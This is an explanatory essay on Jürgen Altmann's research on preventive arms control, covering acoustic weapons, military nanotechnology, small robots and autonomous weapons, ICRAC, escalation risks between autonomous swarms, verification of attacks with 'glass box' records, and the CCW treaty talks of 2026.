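In the 1990s the American armed forces took an interest in "non-lethal" weapons, meant to disable people without killing them. Newspapers and magazines described sound weapons that could make a crowd vomit or lose control of its bowels, usually with infrasound, which is too low to hear. Altmann examined these claims in a 70-page article, *Acoustic Weapons – A Prospective Assessment* (2001). He found that infrasound does not have the drastic effects claimed for it. Audible sound can cause pain, but it is hard to cause pain at a distance without also damaging people's hearing.

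Hearing damage begins to build up at sound levels far below those that cause pain. Sound becomes reliably painful at about 140 decibels, but a common workplace rule allows only eight hours a day at 85 decibels and halves the time for every 3 decibels more. By a rough calculation from these textbook values, the limit at 140 decibels is less than a tenth of a second. The rule protects people who are exposed daily for a whole working life, so a single second at this level need not deafen anyone. But someone who cannot get away, perhaps because of the crowd behind them, may permanently lose part of their hearing.

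Distance makes it worse. At 140 decibels, sound carries 100 watts through every square metre. A source that radiates equally in all directions would have to fill a sphere with a radius of 50 metres, which has a surface of about 31,000 square metres:

100 W/m² × 4π × (50 m)² ≈ 3.1 megawatts.

That is about two-thirds of the sound power of a Minuteman missile at launch. A person 5 metres from the source would be exposed to 160 decibels, which is ten times the sound pressure of 140 decibels.

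A beam would need much less power, but sound spreads by diffraction, just as laser light does. Infrasound has wavelengths of 17 metres or more, so a device that fits on a truck sends it out in all directions. A high-pitched tone with a wavelength of 10 centimetres can form a beam. From a source one metre wide, the beam would be about 5 metres across at a distance of 50 metres, and some 2 kilowatts would be enough if the air carried the sound without loss. But the crests of very strong sound waves travel slightly faster than the troughs, so the wave steepens into a series of small shocks that turn its energy into heat. Extra power then mostly warms the air. Altmann concluded that a source about a metre in size could not cause pain or other severe effects beyond some tens of metres.

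Earplugs protect quite well against an acoustic weapon, so it would work best against bystanders who had not expected it. Altmann thought preventive limits might be possible because armies and police forces would give up very little by accepting them.

### From microsystems to nanotechnology

Also in 2001, Altmann published a book on the military uses of microsystems, devices with working parts measured in thousandths of a millimetre. Such parts can sense acceleration or rotation, for example, which makes it possible to steer even a small projectile. In a 2003 article for German physicists, he concentrated on two uses, implants in soldiers' bodies and small robots. A robot shrunk to a tenth of its length has about a thousandth of the volume, and therefore a thousandth of the room for batteries and explosives. It would be useless against a tank, but it could still kill a sleeping person or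 disable a radar.

Nanotechnology deals with structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size, the scale of atoms and large molecules. A human hair is at least 50,000 nanometres thick. Altmann began studying the military uses of nanotechnology with Mark Gubrud, an American physicist. They published a first paper on the risks in 2002 and two more in 2004. Altmann's report for the DSF followed in 2005, and a longer book, *Military Nanotechnology*, in 2006.

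Altmann first compared what countries were spending on military nanotechnology research. The United States spent about 0.6 per cent of its $40 billion military research budget on it, or some $240 million a year. He had no figures for Russia and China, so he assumed the same share he had estimated for Britain and France, about a tenth of a per cent, which gave $2 million for Russia and $1 million for China. Including other countries, he put the total outside the United States at $30 to $40 million, and concluded cautiously that the United States was outspending the rest of the world by a factor of four to ten. The figure for China was the weakest, because it relied on a 1994 estimate of the country's military research budget. Even so, the American lead was large enough that Altmann saw a crucial role for the United States in both arms control and the spread of the technology.

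He then listed the possible uses, from computers and armour to satellites, and estimated whether each might arrive within five years, in five to ten, in ten to twenty, or later. He put ideas that merely did not contradict the laws of nature, such as a tiny fusion bomb ignited by antimatter, in a separate category.

Every use on the list raised the danger of an arms race and of proliferation, so only the other criteria could separate the worst cases from the rest. Small robots did badly on nearly all of those. A country could smuggle them into an opponent's command posts and radar stations before a war and leave them there until it wanted to strike. The opponent might find a few, but could hardly tell whether they were there to spy or to attack. In a crisis, each side would have to prepare for an attack from inside its own bases with almost no warning. Such robots would also suit assassins,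 and the police might never find out who had sent them.

Altmann did not think that everything about military nanotechnology was bad. More precise weapons need less explosive and could harm fewer civilians, and cheap sensors could warn of poison gas. He proposed limits in seven areas:

| Technology | Main danger | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very small sensors | help surprise attacks; spying on citizens | ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm |
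| Metal-free firearms and munitions | terrorists could get them past metal detectors | no development; keep the CFE Treaty up to date for other new weapons |
| Implants and other changes to soldiers' bodies | armies settle the matter before society has debated it | ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses |
| Armed autonomous systems | very short reaction times; cannot reliably recognise civilians | ban, or at least a human decision on every use of a weapon |
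| Small robots | hidden attack from inside; assassination | ban below 20 to 50 cm, with very few exceptions |
| Small satellites and launchers | attacks on early-warning satellites | general ban on space weapons |
| New chemical and biological agents | poisons for selected groups or organs | uphold and strengthen the existing conventions |

Several of these limits restrict size because an inspector can check it by looking. Altmann considered limits on small guidance systems extremely difficult to verify, since an inspector cannot see how well a missile steers. Sensors like those of the Bochum project would remain legal because they are larger than 5 centimetres. Altmann knew that secret services would go on using smaller bugs even if a treaty banned them, but he wanted to keep armies from scattering them by the thousand.

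### How good were the forecasts?

In 2017 Altmann reviewed his estimates. About a third of the dates had turned out roughly right, and he moved the others back by five to ten years. He saw no reason to change the list of the most dangerous uses. He had thus been much better at predicting what armies would want than when, though he judged the list himself both times.

In 2005 Altmann expected small robots within five to twenty years, which was one of his better forecasts. In January 2017 the Pentagon announced a test in which fighter jets had released 103 small drones, each with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. The drones were unarmed, but their size was within the range he had wanted to ban. His forecast for implants was less accurate. A ten-year moratorium agreed in 2005 would have run out in 2015, before any army was known to give healthy soldiers such devices.

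In the 2006 book, Altmann also wrote that machines would need at least a decade to distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as people do. By 2017 he thought this estimate was too low and that they would need at least two more decades. Artificial intelligence has since advanced so quickly that his revised estimate now looks less reliable than the original.

### Would states agree to such limits?

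States have rarely agreed to limit weapons before they were built. The main reason, which the political scientist Harald Müller gave in 1996, is that planners will not give up a new weapon for an arms control agreement while they cannot fully judge what it might do for them. Yet preventive arms control has to begin at this stage, because once the advantage is clear, the country that has it will want to keep it.

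Another difficulty is that much of the technology is civilian. Altmann expected private industry to lead in computers, energy storage and medicine, and armies to use the results. He expected armies to lead in more specifically military uses, but acknowledged that small robots might one day find a civilian market. Shops now sell camera drones less than 50 centimetres across, and soldiers in Ukraine have used them to drop grenades. A general ban on machines of this size was conceivable in 2005, but today it would mean taking them away from millions of owners.

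The best-known success of preventive arms control is the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon. This was a fairly easy case because most armies saw little use for the weapon, many people found it repulsive, and the protocol doesn't restrict lasers used for range-finding or for disabling optical equipment. The protocol also has no provisions for verification, so it would not have passed the fourth step of the FONAS procedure.

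Altmann can point to harder cases. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained two superpowers in a field very important to both, at least until the United States withdrew in 2002. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid even developing such arms. But he concedes that none of these agreements significantly slowed the general race for better weapons during or after the Cold War.

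In 2005 Altmann appealed to the United States' self-interest, arguing that the most dangerous uses of nanotechnology would threaten it too if opponents or terrorists acquired them. Terrorists would be unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would get them from countries that had, so a treaty among those countries would also protect its members from groups that had not signed it. This is a good argument against being the first to build a weapon, but it is weaker once a government believes a rival is already building it.

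Technical analysis can sometimes remove the motive for acquiring a weapon instead. A general who has read that a sound cannon does not work at 100 metres or against people wearing earplugs has less reason to want one. This only works for weapons that perform poorly, unlike small drones.

In 2026 Altmann called the political situation extremely unfavourable for preventive arms control, but argued that the research should still be done soon. He wanted proposals to be ready if relations improved, and thought the research itself might help improve them. The first reason is stronger, because definitions and inspection methods take years to work out and a political opening may not last that long.

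## Why did he help found ICRAC, and what has he argued about autonomous weapons?

Altmann's interest in autonomous weapons grew out of his work on very small robots. When he studied microsystems for FONAS in 2000 and 2001, most of the military robots he considered were small or tiny. His later nanotechnology study covered uncrewed vehicles of every size. By the end of the decade, the large ones had become the urgent problem. The United States and Britain were attacking people in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan with remotely controlled aircraft, and more and more countries were developing their own.

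In 2009 the German Foundation for Peace Research agreed to fund an eighteen-month project on armed uncrewed vehicles. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview published in Austria in March 2010, Altmann said he wanted to survey the existing systems, predict those of the next twenty years, judge them by the criteria of preventive arms control, and work out limits that inspectors could check.

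He presented the results to members of parliament in Berlin in September 2012. By then more than 75 countries owned uncrewed aircraft, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013) ("Uncrewed armed systems"), and the German government wanted to buy armed ones. The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, had argued that a drone was simply an aircraft without a pilot. The peace researcher Michael Brzoska replied in the same volume that the lack of a pilot was the danger, because a government may use force sooner if it risks none of its own soldiers.

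### The founding of ICRAC

Four scholars founded ICRAC in 2009: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and Altmann. They were worried about the civilians killed in remotely controlled attacks, and about serious proposals to let computers decide whom to kill. Their founding statement called for international talks on five points:

- the risk that uncrewed systems make it easier to start a war;
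- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because machines should not make the decision to kill people;
- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on stationing them where they threaten other states;
- a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons;
- a ban on robot weapons in space.

Only the second point is about autonomy. The last three are classic arms control and similar to what Altmann had already proposed in his nanotechnology work.

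Altmann said in 2010 that governments had hardly reacted at first, although conference organisers, including the military, regularly invited the committee's members to speak. In September 2010 the committee held an expert workshop in Berlin. Its closing statement demanded a ban on autonomous weapons, robotic space weapons and new kinds of uncrewed nuclear carriers, and restrictions on remotely controlled weapons. Altmann helped draft the statement and signed it, though he would have preferred to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles.

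Altmann wrote his best-known papers on the subject with Frank Sauer and Mark Gubrud, who were not among ICRAC's founders. Sauer was active in the committee by December 2011, when his post *IRF* on its website drew attention to Altmann's interview (Sauer, 2011). Gubrud was writing for the committee by 2013.

The parties to the CCW, the convention that also covers blinding lasers, held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Altmann and Sauer reported on it for a German peace research journal. According to ICRAC, Altmann delivered its statement at the second meeting, on 15 April 2015, about the problems that growing autonomy creates for the laws of war.

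### How two autonomous forces could start a war by accident

Altmann's most distinctive argument is about speed. In a 2004 article on nanotechnology, he wrote that autonomous weapons would act and react so fast that two opponents who had them would be under strong pressure to attack quickly. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, credits him with the first description of this dynamic. Sauer is not neutral, since he and Altmann wrote the fullest version of the argument together, but the 2004 article is five years older than the next work he cites on the dangers to stability.

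Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, consider a severe crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Suppose that the swarms are 3 kilometres apart and carry missiles that fly at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. A missile then reaches the other side in

3,000 m / 300 m/s = 10 seconds.

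Before a side can respond to an attack on its swarm, a sensor has to detect the launch, the data have to reach an operator, the operator has to judge whether the attack is real, and the order has to travel back. Altmann and Sauer estimate up to a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought. A side that waits for a human decision may therefore lose its swarm before it can respond, which gives both governments a reason to leave the decision to software.

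The software could then start a war that neither government wants. One side's program mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and sends its drones into evasive manoeuvres. The other side's program is set to treat sudden movements as a sign of attack, so it fires real missiles, and the first side's program fires back. Apart from the first false signal, both programs have worked as designed. Nobody could have tested the two programs together beforehand, because neither side would show its software to the other.

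Altmann and Sauer point out that programs already interact in this way in business. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million. One seller's program always set its price just below a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round. On 6 May 2010 automatic trading contributed to a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's emergency rules halted the crash by suspending trade, but no authority above the states could suspend a battle in the same way.

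During the Cold War, people checked warnings of nuclear attack. Both superpowers received false ones, some from sunlight reflected off clouds and one from a training tape someone had loaded by mistake. Missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so officers had time to check, and each time they found the error.

The market examples explain the mechanism well but give little indication of how likely it is. A bookseller can leave a pricing program unattended because a silly price does no harm. Generals have much more to lose, and they could program their swarms to retreat when in doubt. But a swarm that retreats or hesitates may lose to one that does not, and neither side knows how the other has programmed its swarm. Altmann and Sauer accept that the argument applies only when both sides have such weapons.

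The stakes would be higher between nuclear powers. Small drones could damage the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on, and underwater vehicles could track the submarines that carry missiles. An attacker might have little confidence that such a strike would work, but the possibility would make the other side nervous.

In 2022 Altmann, Ole Lemke and Martin Degeling applied agent-based modelling to crisis escalation from autonomous weapons in a conference paper listed by TU Dortmund. In such a model, each simulated weapon follows its own rules, for instance about how close an opponent may come before it fires. The weapons react to one another, and researchers can repeat the run with different rules or distances to see when shooting starts. This can identify dangerous combinations of rules and distances, but it cannot predict how likely a real war is, because armies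 keep their actual rules secret.

### What should states limit?

In a long article of 2013, Altmann concluded that states should ideally ban armed uncrewed vehicles altogether. He would have exempted existing cruise and ballistic missiles, and the automatic guns and missiles with which ships already defend themselves. Since he did not expect the United States, Britain or Israel to agree, he also worked out a second-best solution:

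| Type of vehicle or use | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Autonomous attack | ban; a person decides on every single use of a weapon |
| Nuclear weapons | no new kinds of uncrewed carrier, and so no bombers without a crew |
| Weapons in space | general ban |
| Vehicles smaller than 20 to 50 cm | ban, whether armed or not, with narrow civilian exceptions |
| Other remotely controlled armed vehicles | maximum numbers for each category |

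He modelled his maximum numbers on the CFE Treaty, whose negotiators had foreseen uncrewed weapons and deliberately left the crew out of their definitions. However, the treaty defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, so a country could build light armed robots without limit. It sets no minimum weight for combat aircraft, so a drone of a few kilograms would count the same as a fighter jet against a country's quota. Altmann therefore suggested weight classes for aircraft, with thresholds at 100 and 1,000 kilograms. He would have allowed only a few times as many light aircraft as heavy ones, because large numbers of small drones are well suited to surprise attacks.

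The war in Ukraine has made this part of the proposal out of date, because both armies use up small attack drones in numbers far beyond any quota he had in mind. The war has also made it a greater disadvantage to require a human decision for every attack. That decision needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, while a drone that finds its target without a link is immune to jamming. In 2010 Altmann even wanted remotely controlled vehicles to destroy themselves if they lost contact, a rule that would make an army lose its drones to any opponent with a good jammer.

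### Checking an attack afterwards

A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look alike. The difference may be a single setting in the software, so inspectors cannot tell them apart by counting or measuring them. No army would let inspectors read the software, and even if one did, it could change the setting back within minutes after they left.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed in 2013, in an ICRAC working paper, to check the attacks instead of the weapons. Asaro had presented the basic idea of recording every attack at the Berlin workshop. As Altmann and Sauer describe the method, it would work like this:

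1. Every weapon system covered by the treaty has a recorder called a "glass box". The name contrasts with the black box of an aircraft, because all parties know how the hardware and software of a glass box work.
2. At each attack, the state saves the data that passed between weapon and operator just before and during the commands to select and attack the target. It keeps this record itself.
3. The glass box stores a hash of the record, together with the exact time of the attack command. A hash is a short code that a public formula calculates from the data.
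4. If another party suspects that the attack was autonomous, the state has to hand over the record, in encrypted form, to an international organisation.
5. The investigators calculate the hash again. If it matches the stored one, the record is the original, and they can see whether a person gave the command.

The hash is useful because changing even one frame of video produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a second record with the same code. It also reveals nothing about the contents, so a state can keep its military secrets unless a suspicion arises.

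But the method has gaps. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record later, but the record may have been false from the start, for example if a computer acted in place of the operator. A state could also keep some drones without glass boxes. And the record would look perfect even if the operator approved every target within a second, with hardly any real decision. Altmann's 2013 article suggested observing tests and training as well, which would make it harder to prepare a hidden autonomous force.

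Records also support the laws of war more than they support stability. They can help deter unlawful attacks by making it easier to convict the state responsible. But they don't help in the ten seconds of a crisis, because each side would still have to fear that the other had switched its drones to autonomous mode that morning.

### Would rivals cheat, and would machines make fewer mistakes?

Armin Krishnan, who wrote a 2009 book on killer robots, doubted that states would accept a ban, and thought that checking it would require too much access to their software. He preferred rules for using autonomous weapons, such as allowing them only in areas where reconnaissance had found nothing but military targets. Altmann replied that this restriction would remove much of the military advantage, and that the situation inside an area could change if a group of refugees walked in. Krishnan also wanted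 to prohibit software that learns, but Altmann thought this would be even harder to verify than a ban on autonomous attack. He also pointed out that the laws of war already contain many rules that nobody can check in advance, such as the one against using incendiary weapons on civilians.

The fear that a less scrupulous rival will build such weapons is harder to answer. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. Altmann and Sauer reply that a lead would not last. Others can copy or steal software much more easily than they can build a nuclear weapon, so the country that goes first gains a brief advantage and then faces the same weapons. Like Altmann's earlier appeal to American self-interest over nanotechnology, this argument gives a government little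 reason to stop if its rivals do not.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could fight more humanely than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger and, with no instinct to save themselves, could hold their fire until they were sure of the target. Altmann did not rule this out, but expected armies to introduce autonomous attack long before the machines were good enough. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, a 2024 article, raises a related objection, arguing that unreliability affects where, when and how armies may use a weapon but does not justify a verdict on all autonomous weapons. This is right about mistaken identity, since a weapon that cannot recognise civilians may still be acceptable in the open sea. But the danger of escalation would exist even between two swarms over an empty ocean, and better recognition of civilians would not reduce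 it.

### Altmann on artificial intelligence

In the 2010 interview, Altmann said that machines should decide on attacks only after they had proved that they could assess a complex situation in war as well as a capable human commander. He did not expect this for one or two decades, because AI had progressed slowly for fifty years and respected roboticists were sceptical about the next few decades. He also cited RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hoped to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century.

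If machines one day performed consistently better than people, he conceded, one could argue that ethics and the laws of war required armies to replace their soldiers. But he thought AI at or above the human level would raise questions far beyond war and could bring existential dangers. It might then be rational for humanity to forbid developing such systems altogether. Armies would resist the necessary inspections, so he thought a ban might require a different international order, in which a democratically controlled world authority held the monopoly on legitimate force.

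His two decades end in 2030, so the forecast could still come true. But his main reason for it, that AI was progressing slowly, has not held up. AI systems in 2026 write complex software, work on long tasks by themselves and solve research problems in mathematics. This does not prove that AI can judge a battle, where data are poor and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. Still, the case for a ban would be weak today if it depended on machines being incompetent. The argument from speed has held up better, since more capable machines give armies more reason to remove slow humans from the decision.

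### Advice to the Bundestag and recent writing

Altmann has advised the German Bundestag on uncrewed weapons since 2008, when he and five colleagues wrote a report on their military uses. In October 2018 he and Gubrud delivered another report, on the technologies behind autonomous weapons, to the parliament's technology assessment office, which published its own study of the subject in 2020. He also submitted a written statement on autonomous weapons to the subcommittee on arms control for its public session of 6 November 2019. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a German AI conference in Kassel six weeks earlier, he granted that shooting without human control has military advantages, but warned of uncontrolled escalation and called for an international prohibition.

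According to Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* ("The limits of automation in war"), the German armed forces now intend to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. Marxsen urges the government to work hard for international rules.

Altmann returned to small weapons, publishing studies of small armed aircraft and missiles with colleagues in Dortmund in 2022 and 2023. He also contributes to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. In his March 2026 article, he extended the argument about speed to military AI in general, which could leave much less time for warning and reaction. He added that quantum technologies might help to detect submarines and so endanger a country's ability to retaliate. He expects political arguments to count as much as scientific ones in limiting such technologies.

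### The treaty talks in November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In April 2017, 19 governments wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, halfway through the convention's Seventh Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate some autonomous weapons without banning them, but support for a treaty has clearly grown.

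After the Geneva session of September 2026, states had a text to consider. Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the Review Conference, planned for 16 to 20 November, would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on Saturday 21 November, after the conference had overrun, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open what it would contain and whether it would be binding. The 128 countries will continue to talk until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

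The supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Altmann cited both in 2013 as cases where concern for civilians had prevailed over military interests. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons disreputable and restrain the countries that signed it. But accidental escalation is a danger between powers that both have these weapons, and a treaty without Russia and the United States would do little to prevent it.
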